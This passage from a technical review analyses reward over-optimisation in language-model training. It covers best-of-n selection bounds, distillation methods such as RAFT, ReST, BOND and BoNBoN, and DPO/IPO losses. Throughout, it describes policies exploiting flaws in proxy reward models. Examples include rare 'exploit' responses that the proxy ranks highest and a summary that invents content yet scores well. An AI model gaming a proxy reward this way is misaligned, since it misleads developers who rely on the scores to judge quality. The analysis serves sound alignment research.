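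Their theorem also describes the whole curve. They argue that as n increases, the expected gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Which happens depends on how gold reward changes with proxy score at the two ends of the ranking.

| Gold reward among the lowest-scoring responses | Gold reward among the highest-scoring responses | Effect of increasing n |
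|---|---|---|
| Rises with the proxy | Rises with the proxy | Steady improvement |
| Rises with the proxy | Falls with the proxy | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls with the proxy | Rises with the proxy | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls with the proxy | Falls with the proxy | Steady decline |

A proxy belongs in the second row if it separates terrible answers from mediocre ones but scores the best ones inaccurately. Many reward models plausibly fit this description, which is why Khalaf and colleagues call over-optimisation inevitable.

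As stated, the theorem covers any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose that good responses, with gold reward 1, occupy two separate bands of the proxy's ranking, from the 75th to the 85th percentile and from the 99.8th to the 99.9th, and that all others have gold reward 0. The expected gold reward then rises and falls twice as n grows. It climbs from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.21 at n = 5, drops to 0.04 at n = 30, recovers to 0.25 near n = 700 and then falls towards zero. The theorem's conclusion holds if g has at most one turning point, as it does in the example with exploits.

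The curve can also peak at a value of n below 1, as it does when the good responses cluster around the 20th percentile of the proxy. Even best-of-2 then does harm, because it returns those responses only 40% as often as a single sample does.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and scored them with a reward model. They set the gold reward equal to this proxy except among the top-scoring summaries, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. Best-of-n improved and then declined as n grew. This illustrates the theory but cannot test it, because they put the error where the theory requires one. Their other experiment used trained proxies with 44 million parameters, a 1.4-billion-parameter reference model, and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The same rise and fall appeared without being built in, but results from proxies this small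 are weak evidence about the reward models now in use.

### Coverage: whether the samples contain a good answer

Selection can only return what the reference model produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine this limit with the proxy's errors in a single bound. They compare best-of-n with some better policy π* and measure how well the reference model covers it by

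C = average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over responses drawn from π*

A low C means good coverage. C is 100 if π* behaves like the reference model restricted to the best 1% of its responses, and a million if it is restricted to the best one in a million.

The other ingredient is ε², the proxy's average squared error over the reference model's responses. For gold rewards between 0 and 1, and once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall of best-of-n relative to π* is at most a constant times

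C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

The first term shrinks with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term grows because, by the reweighting formula, best-of-n can multiply the probability of a response by up to n. An average squared error of ε² under the reference model can therefore become as much as n·ε² among the selected responses. Taking the square root gives an error of up to √n·ε in units of reward.

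If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the constants and the logarithm, the bound is 0.67 at n = 16, falls to its minimum of 0.19 near n = 160, and rises to 1.00 at n = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. The n that minimises the bound grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the proxy's error to one eighth makes that n about four times as large.

This is a worst-case result. Huang and colleagues proved that for any large n there are problems where the shortfall grows in proportion to √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. In these problems, the proxy's errors fall on responses that the reference model rarely produces, like the exploits above. The same average error can be harmless if spread evenly. A developer who knows only ε cannot tell which case applies, and the best n may differ from prompt to prompt.

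They also found that some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no selection method can guarantee a shortfall below about ¼·√(C·ε²). Best-of-n can do worse than this even with the ideal n, with a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. This is because n must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid exploits, and there may be no single value that does both well. More cautious selection rules handle these two requirements separately.

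Best-of-n does much better under a stricter coverage condition, where the ratio π*/π_ref has a low maximum and not just a low average. The first term of the bound then shrinks exponentially with n, so a moderate n is enough and the shortfall is again proportional to ε. Problems whose answers are either right or wrong fit this condition. If π* picks among the correct answers just as the reference model would, the ratio is the same for all of them, so its average and maximum are equal.

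Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on such problems, using correctness as the gold measure, which avoids the weaknesses of a learned gold model. With a weak reward model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, rose and then fell as n increased. The figures below give the change in accuracy for the language model Phi-3-Mini at n = 8,192, relative to a single sample.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
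|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

With the weakest reward model, picking the best of more than 8,000 samples per question gave worse results on GSM8K than taking one sample. The two strongest reward models still gave large gains at this n, although a smaller n might have done better. The 7-billion-parameter reward model was not the best on MATH, so size alone doesn't determine how well a reward model works when picking from many samples.

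### How much selection a set of comparisons can support

The coverage analysis takes ε as given, but developers choose how many comparisons to collect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues related that number to the best gold reward that any optimisation can reach.

They imagine a large pool of possible responses with independent gold rewards, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant, so p reflects how far comparisons from some prompts carry over to others. The only information about quality comes from M comparisons between responses in the pool, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. If a policy may move at most K nats from a reference model that knows nothing about the rewards, its average gain in gold reward satisfies

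gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways, and the smaller bound applies.

1. **The KL budget.** Under the reference model, the chosen response's gold reward is a plain normal draw. A standard inequality about relative entropy then limits the gain from moving K nats to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The tightest choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K).
2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

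The first limit is fairly tight for best-of-n. At n = 16, the divergence is 1.84 nats and the limit is 1.92σ, while selecting with a perfect proxy gains 1.77σ. In terms of d, the limit is √2·σ·d, a straight line like the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

The second limit grows slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 0.01, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. The two limits meet when the divergence K is about log(2pM). Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, the largest n worth using grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

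Aouad and colleagues also showed that the bound is nearly attainable. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound, even if the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise. The proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, so its average score for the chosen response matches the average gold reward. Gold reward therefore plateaus as this proxy is optimised harder, and never falls. The law describes how high the peak can be, and the drop beyond it has to come from proxies that are worse estimates than their data allow.

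The researchers trained Qwen3 proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts on coding, mathematics and other topics, and the researchers paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. To test the proxies, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward achieved by selecting responses with each proxy.

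They then fitted a + b·f(M) to this peak for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the peak's variation across differently trained proxies that each curve explains.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

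With clean labels, the predicted form had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest one. The noise reversed about a third of the labels.

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. The predicted form, √(log M), fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. For the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. The two functions are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the whole range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range.

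The gold rewards were not normally distributed either. Their distributions leaned towards low scores on all four prompts the researchers examined, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not fully met. The peaks are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best n using gold scores on the test prompts, which a developer would not have.

Aouad and colleagues tested two methods that choose among responses the reference model has already written, without training its weights further. One was best-of-n. The other reweighted the same 8,192 samples exponentially by proxy reward, which imitates the exact solution for reinforcement learning. The fits for the two methods were almost identical. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing policy training and human preferences next.

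## Training a model to imitate its best samples

Best-of-n distillation trains a policy to match the distribution π_n. A perfectly trained policy would do this with a single sample per answer. The methods differ in which samples they draw and how they measure the policy's distance from π_n.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains the policy on the winner for each prompt as if a person had written it. The loss is

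−log π(y_best|x)

averaged over prompts, and each update makes the winning responses more probable. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is at its minimum when π = π_n.

Dong and colleagues (2023) turned this into a loop of sampling, ranking and fine-tuning in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning). A forum post about the method, *An alternative of PPO towards alignment*, explains that the model being trained can generate the candidates, so each round selects from samples produced by the previous round's model. Because sampling and training are separate steps, developers can read the selected examples before training on them. Dong and colleagues suggest this as a guard against flaws in the reward model. It works for flaws a reader would notice, such as padding, but less well for fluent false statements.

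*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre et al., 2023) replaces the fixed n with a proxy-reward threshold. An outer loop samples responses from the latest policy. An inner loop fine-tunes on that batch several times, raising the threshold each time and keeping only the responses above it. Raising the threshold, like raising n, optimises the proxy harder. In the earlier example, where 1% of samples are exploits and the proxy ranks them highest, exploits make up 10% of the training examples if the threshold admits the top tenth of responses, and half if it admits the top fiftieth.

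*Beyond Human Data* (2023) adapts ReST to problems with right and wrong answers, where the reward is either 0 or 1, so every threshold between them selects the same responses. Each round of this version fine-tunes the original base model instead of the previous round's policy, to limit drift and over-fitting to the task.

These papers were not designed to find over-optimisation. Dong and colleagues reported gains in reward and other automated metrics. Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation and found gains in human evaluation as well. Human evaluation is a gold measure, so the translations probably improved overall, but their quality could have peaked earlier in training and then fallen.

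Training on winners can also harm a model when the reward is perfectly accurate. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in which a solution is a path through a graph of reasoning steps, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In one example, the question is whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11. Comparing the digits from left to right gives the right answer, and so does a calculation, but only calculation works when the question is whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0. Suppose the base model seldom calculates. Bu and colleagues proved that enough training on successful samples, without a KL penalty, pushes the probability of the rare method towards zero, and the model then fails on the questions that need it. This is a loss of coverage rather than over-optimisation. It matters most when sampling and training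 are repeated, because each round can select only from what the policy still produces.

### Repeated rounds multiply n

After one exact round of distillation, the policy is π_n, and a response from it is at or below quantile q of the original reference model with probability qⁿ. In the second round, the best of n such responses is at or below q only if all n are, which has probability (qⁿ)ⁿ = q^(n²). After k rounds the exponent is n^k, so k exact rounds of best-of-n against the same proxy are equivalent to a single round of best-of-n^k.

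Two rounds with n = 16 are therefore equivalent to best-of-256, but take only 32 samples per prompt. In the exploit example, the policy returns an exploit on 15% of prompts after one round and on 92% after two. The expected gold reward falls from 0.32 to about −4.5.

Small rounds postpone the decline but do not prevent it.

| Exact rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent n | Share of exploits | Gold reward |
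|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 8% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 16 | 15% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 32 | 28% | −0.31 |
| 6 | 64 | 47% | −1.50 |
| 8 | 256 | 92% | −4.47 |

The third round is the last one that helps. A developer who watches only the proxy reward would miss this, because the proxy reward rises in every round. Restarting from the base model each time would not change these figures, since the training examples still come from the latest policy. Retraining the reward model between rounds would change them, because it would change the proxy.

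Real imitation is inexact, and its errors can reduce or worsen over-optimisation. Suppose that after each round the policy is an even mixture of the old policy and the best-of-16 target. In this case inexact imitation has a similar effect to a smaller n, and the share of exploits is 8% after one round and 41% after two, instead of 15% and 92% with exact imitation.

Training on the best samples can also overshoot, because a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, and a habit it learns from the winners on some prompts can spread to others. Under reinforcement learning, such a habit can become almost universal, as in the over-optimised summaries from 2020, which nearly all ended with the same plea for help. If the first round of fine-tuning raised the share of exploits from 15% to 30%, more than 99% of the winners in the second round would be exploits.

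Best-of-n sampling raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most n, but this limit doesn't apply to a policy trained to imitate it. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model on best-of-n samples, with n from 10 to 600, and found that it moved too far from the reference model for the reward it gained. Gui and colleagues used a larger model with n = 8 and saw only a marginal improvement over the reference model. A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every feature of a winning response, including the many that have nothing to do with why it won.

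### Variational best-of-n: rewarding the rank

Amini and colleagues' own method trains on the policy's responses instead of on the winners. It minimises KL(π ‖ π_n), the divergence of the policy from the best-of-n distribution, or equivalently maximises

−KL(π ‖ π_n) = average of [log π_n(y) − log π(y)], over responses drawn from π

Let F(y) be the probability that a reference sample has a strictly lower proxy reward than y. If no two responses have the same proxy reward, the exact best-of-n probability is

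π_n(y) = (F(y) + π_ref(y))ⁿ − F(y)ⁿ

Multiplying out the first power produces a term F(y)ⁿ, which cancels, and n other terms, none of them negative. One of these is n · F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y). Dropping the rest, and then the factor n, can only make the expression smaller, so

π_n(y) ≥ F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y)

Taking logarithms and substituting into the objective gives the lower bound:

−KL(π ‖ π_n) ≥ (n − 1) · E[log F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

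The dropped factor would add log n to the right-hand side, a constant that does not affect which policy is best. With log n restored, the two sides are almost equal whenever individual responses are improbable, as they are for long answers. In the film-review experiments described below, training on the bound worked about as well as training on the full objective.

The bound has the same form as the usual penalised objective, with log F in place of the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-16 corresponds to β = 0.067 and best-of-100 to β = 0.010.

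The objective uses proxy rewards only through F, which counts how many reference samples a response outscores. Squaring positive scores, or multiplying them all by 100, doesn't change these comparisons, so the objective stays the same.

To estimate F, Amini and colleagues sample responses from the reference model before training and store their proxy rewards. During training, the policy generates one response per prompt, the reward model scores it, and F is estimated as the share of stored scores below that score. PPO then updates the weights. Raising n requires no extra samples because n is only a number in the objective. With 200 stored scores, the estimated distribution differed detectably from a 600-sample estimate on only 0.06% of prompts. However, 200 scores cannot distinguish between responses within the top 0.5%, where the best of 512 samples falls 92% of the time. At large n, the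 policy therefore learns from a coarse approximation of the target.

The logarithm makes this reward steep at the bottom of the ranking and nearly flat at the top. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 1.6, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.1. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derived essentially the same reward in *BOND* and conjecture that its shape and its dependence on rank alone make it more robust to reward hacking than standard reinforcement learning. They did not test the conjecture, and it can be only partly right. A rank-based reward removes the danger of one wildly inflated score, but it does not protect against a bad response at the top of the ranking, because that response earns the highest reward.

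Amini and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, GPT-2, already fine-tuned on film reviews, was given the opening of a review and had to continue it. The reward was a classifier's probability that the result was positive. They trained 32 or 33 models with each method, varying n or β, and looked for the Pareto front, the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence.

| Method | Share of the front, by win rate | Share of the front, by average reward |
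|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n at query time did better than all of them. The win rate and the average reward both came from the classifier that the models were trained against, so a model that had learned to exploit the classifier's errors would have scored higher. The experiment had no gold reward, so it measured only how efficiently each method raises the proxy.

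In the summarisation experiment, the reference model and the proxy reward model were Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, and a separate Pythia reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored the results. When the policies sampled at low temperature, and so stuck closely to their most probable words, variational best-of-n had significantly higher win rates than PPO. At higher temperatures the two were about equal. The policies trained only on posts about relationships but mostly did about as well on other topics.

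This experiment used one setting for each method, n = 100 for variational best-of-n and β = 0.05 for PPO, so it cannot show whether either method's gold reward was still rising or had already peaked. Amini and colleagues called the two settings equivalent, although by their own formula n = 100 corresponds to β = 0.01. Log F and a raw reward have no common scale in any case, so part of the difference between the methods' results may come from how hard each one optimised.

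One published example also gives reason for caution about the gold model. The post is by a woman who worries that she and her boyfriend spend every evening watching series or playing Minecraft or board games. At the lowest temperature, the best-of-100 summary lists sex among the couple's routine activities, though the post never mentions it. The gold model scored this summary at 7.14 and the reference model's vague but accurate one at 5.83.

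### BOND: two divergences and a moving target

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions lead to different kinds of imitation. Supervised fine-tuning on winners minimises KL(π_n ‖ π), which is large if the policy misses anything that best-of-n would produce, so the policy tends to spread out. Variational best-of-n minimises KL(π ‖ π_n), which is large if the policy produces things that best-of-n would not, so the policy tends to concentrate on a few safe responses. BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, combines the two in a weighted sum called the Jeffreys divergence:

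(1 − w) · KL(π_n ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_n)

Developers optimise the first term by drawing n responses from the reference model and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring one. They optimise the second by drawing responses from the policy and applying reinforcement learning with the log-quantile reward.

A large n makes the first term expensive, so Sessa and colleagues exploit the compounding of rounds. They distil best-of-n with a small n from an anchor, a copy of the model that starts as the reference model, then move the anchor to the current policy and repeat. In their practical algorithm, J-BOND, n is 2 and the anchor moves continuously. A training step has five parts:

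1. Draw one response from the policy and two from the anchor, and score all three with the proxy.
2. Increase the policy's probability of the better anchor response.
3. Give the policy's response a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. Update the policy by reinforcement learning with this reward, less a penalty for distance from the anchor.
4. Optionally, add a further penalty on that distance.
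5. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, for example 2%.

The value −log 16 makes this crude reward correct on average for a median response. A median response loses to both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is a quarter of −log 16. This equals −log 2, the logarithm of its true quantile of 0.5.

The first test of BOND used XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a T5 language model, and the reward model scored summaries on whether the article supported them. With w = 0.5, the policy had a low KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution in both directions, and its average log-quantile was about as high as with w = 1. Supervised fine-tuning on winners alone, with w = 0, did worse. In a second test, the reward levelled off when the target was best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 from a fixed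 reference model. With an anchor that moved every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising, with about the same increase in KL for each gain, as the compounding formula predicts. All these measurements used the reward that BOND was optimising.

In the main experiment, Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma models for conversation and compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, at four penalty strengths. On the 7-billion-parameter model, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than any REINFORCE run. Its divergence grew linearly during training. This again fits the formula, in which each doubling of the equivalent n adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, once n is large.

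Sessa and colleagues present J-BOND as having the advantage that the developer need not choose n or a penalty strength in advance. The developer still has to decide when to stop training, and that decision now controls the amount of optimisation. Sessa and colleagues recognise that too large an n eventually causes over-optimisation, but their reward curves don't show when this happens, because they also plot only the proxy reward.

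The trained Gemma models were also evaluated with measures other than the proxy. Google's Gemini compared their answers with those of three other models, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better), and the Gemma models were tested on four standard benchmarks.

| Measure | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
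| Gemini's score against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3% | 54.1% |

These are gold measures, and J-BOND did better on all seven, though the judge's scores differ very little. But the researchers evaluated several checkpoints of each method and reported only the best, which would have hidden any later decline in quality during a run.

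### BoNBoN: using the worst sample too

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps only the best of every n responses. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method also uses the worst. For each prompt, it draws n responses from the reference model and makes a preference pair from those with the highest and lowest proxy reward. It then trains the policy to favour the higher-reward response over the other as strongly as the best-of-n distribution π_n does.

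To find this target, take the log-ratio log[π_n(y) / π_ref(y)]. By the best-of-n formula it equals log n + (n − 1) · log Q(y), where Q(y) is the response's quantile. In the difference between the best and worst samples, log n cancels and leaves

(n − 1) · (log Q_best − log Q_worst)

The quantiles of n reference samples are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For a uniform variable U, −log U has an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment. The best of the n samples corresponds to the first bulb to fail and the worst to the last. After the first failure n − 1 bulbs are still working, and the average wait for the next failure is 1/(n − 1). The wait after that is 1/(n − 2), and so on until a single bulb remains, which lasts for another 1 on average. Adding the waits and multiplying by n − 1 gives the average gap:

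(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The gap is 1 for n = 2 and 7 × 2.593, or about 18.2, for n = 8. With n = 8, the policy must therefore make the odds of the best response against the worst roughly 76 million times what they are under the reference model.

The contrastive part of the loss is the squared difference between the policy's gap and this target:

(log[π(y_best) / π_ref(y_best)] − log[π(y_worst) / π_ref(y_worst)] − 18.2)²

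Best-of-8 itself meets the target gap of 18.2 only on average. The gap should be 15.4 for a pair at the 90th and 10th percentiles and 31.5 for a pair at the 90th and 1st, but the loss pulls both towards 18.2. The loss also doesn't determine the probability of either response. A policy can reach zero loss by lowering the log-probability of the best response by 2 and that of the worst by 20.2, and the lost probability then has to go to other responses. Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones.

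BoNBoN combines a rejection-sampling loss, which raises the probability of the best response, with a squared term that adjusts the gap between the best and worst responses. The loss has a weight of 0.005 and the squared term 0.995, which makes their contributions about equal. Unlike variational best-of-n, BoNBoN draws no samples from the policy during training. Its published win rates are proxy measurements, since the reward model that picked the pairs also scored the results.

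In their description of BoNBoN, Amini and colleagues print the reciprocal of the correct gap between the best and worst responses, so their formula gives 0.055 at n = 8. The mistake may be only in the text. If it was also in their code, they trained their version of BoNBoN to separate the two responses only slightly, and its small share of the Pareto front is not evidence against the method.

These experiments with variational best-of-n, BOND and BoNBoN are good evidence that a distilled policy can recover much of best-of-n's proxy gain with a single sample per answer. But none of them plots a gold reward against n, the number of rounds or the length of training, so they don't show whether distillation over-optimises sooner or later than best-of-n at query time. Higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence is not evidence that a policy is resistant to over-optimisation.

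### Changing weights and selecting samples under one proxy

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares training with selection in a case small enough to calculate exactly. Its model has five possible outputs, and the proxy overrates two rare ones.

| Output | Probability under the reference model | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
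| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The average gold reward starts at 0.31. The calculation represents a change of weights by the exponential reweighting that solves the penalised objective exactly, so it leaves out everything that can go wrong when a neural network learns. Selection is ordinary best-of-n.

Under both methods the gold reward rises and then falls. It peaks at 0.666 for the change of weights and at 0.680 for selection. The calculation stops at β = 0.05 for the change of weights, where the gold reward is 0.398, and at n = 4,096 for selection, where it has fallen almost to 0.100, the gold reward of output e. The two methods give nearly the same gold reward at similar KL divergences. Selection ends much lower only because its endpoint has a larger KL divergence.

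| | Change of weights | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Setting at the peak | β ≈ 0.17 | n = 8 |
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Setting where gold reward has fallen to 0.398 | β = 0.05 | n = 50 |
| KL divergence there (nats) | 2.66 | 2.71 |

The agreement depends on the proxy's scores having a moderate range. If the proxy scored output e at 2 instead of 1, best-of-8 would behave as before because the ranking would be the same. At β = 0.17, however, the exponential would give e 96% of the probability, and the gold reward would drop from 0.67 to 0.12. A policy that imitated best-of-8 perfectly would avoid this collapse, even though training had changed its weights, because its target depends on the proxy's ranking rather than its scores.

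When a proxy misranks a common output, the gold reward declines from the start, whether developers change the weights or select samples. The paper's other proxy makes this error by scoring the worthless output a at 0.90, just above the 0.85 it gives to c, the best one. With this proxy, best-of-2 already lowers the gold reward from 0.31 to 0.18, at a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats.

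## The implicit reward in preference losses and what the data leave undetermined

The DPO loss follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective in a few lines of algebra.

### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the exact solution and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

where π* is the best policy and Z(x) is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for any two responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. If we write π for the policy in training, the difference becomes

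z = β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The gap z is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response. Substituting z into the loss for reward models gives the DPO loss, −log σ(z).

Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2023 that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Every set of equivalent rewards includes one of the form β · log(π/π_ref), so DPO's change of variables can in principle represent any reward that a separate model could learn from comparisons.

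A small training step on a pair widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, though the preferred response may itself become less probable. The loss gives each pair a weight of β · σ(−z), where z is the preferred response's lead in implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so z is 0 and σ(−z) is 0.5. The factor is 0.88 for a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by two points, and 0.05 when the preferred response leads by three. The reference model affects only this weight, as can be seen from the derivation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Its probabilities are constants, so they do not affect the direction of the update on a pair. The loss has no term that keeps the policy close to the reference model on responses outside the pairs.

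### One form for DPO, IPO and SLiC

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues wrote all three losses as the average of g(z) over the preference pairs, where g is a convex function.

| Implicit reward gap z | DPO: −log σ(z) | IPO: (z − 1)² | SLiC: max(0, 1 − z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 25 | 0 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, though more and more slowly. Beyond a gap of 1, the SLiC loss is flat and the IPO loss rises.

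Papers differ on the details of SLiC. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) applies the hinge to the policy's own probabilities, without dividing by the reference model's. A separate term uses the reference model to discourage the policy from making the preferred response less probable than it was.

### IPO's objection to DPO

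Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), who introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, objected that β stops limiting the policy when preferences are near certain. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing infinity by β still gives infinity, so the best policy never produces the rejected response, however large β is.

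Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model assigns each a probability of 50%, and every label favours the same one. The table gives the probability of the preferred response.

| β | At the IPO minimum | When the DPO loss has fallen to 0.05 | In the limit of the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 81.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 100% |
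| 0.5 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 100% |

IPO stops where the implicit reward gap is 1, which is exactly where the KL-penalised objective would stop if the preferred response were one point better. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use a coefficient τ, which is half of β in this form of the loss.)

The middle column shows that β still matters to a DPO run that stops early. With plain gradient descent, a policy in this example would take about 3.7 million times as long to reach 99% at β = 5 as at β = 1, because the loss becomes flat. Common optimisers such as Adam weaken this protection. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a flat loss slows it much less. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used Adam for 18,000 steps on three responses with consistent labels. DPO converged on the top response at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

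Unanimous labels are common in preference data because most pairs have only one label. Even if 80% of people would prefer the first response, three labels will all favour it about half the time. The reward difference that best fits unanimous labels is infinite for a separate reward model too, but in practice the model underfits, so its scores stay finite and β limits the policy as intended. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental protection by skipping the reward model.

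Their argument applies most strongly to a network that can memorise each pair. If the network must treat similar pairs alike, and the labels on those pairs split 80 to 20, the DPO loss has a finite minimum at z = log 4, or 1.39. Language models fall somewhere between these cases. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, β did affect how far DPO policies had moved after one pass through the data, but IPO policies generally moved less at the same β.

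IPO's target is a fixed change from the reference model, which may be too small to reverse a bad ranking, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. At β = 0.5, a perfect fit raises the log-ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one by 2 nats. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 3 nats, the trained policy still favours it by 1 nat. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the IPO loss controls the ratio between the two responses in a pair but does not keep the probability of either one close to its starting value. This objection also applies to DPO.

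### A response that nobody judged

This freedom is why a proxy can go wrong without a reward model. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives the smallest example, a prompt with three possible responses. The data contain one label for response 1 over response 2, one for response 2 over response 1, and no comparison of either with response 3. Let the reference model give each response a probability of one third.

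The two labels contribute g(z) and g(−z) to the loss. For DPO, the sum is lowest at z = 0, where the policy gives responses 1 and 2 equal probability. The sum is the same whatever that probability is.

| Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | z | Total DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.08 |

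The last policy has the form (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε), and any small positive ε works. The paper sets ε to zero, which makes the ratio of the first two probabilities undefined.

At β = 0.1, the last policy has an implicit reward of 0.11 for response 3 and −0.58 for each of the other two. It ranks response 3 highest and produces it almost every time, even though no one has judged that response. This is harmless if response 3 is good, but the loss would be the same if it were nonsense.

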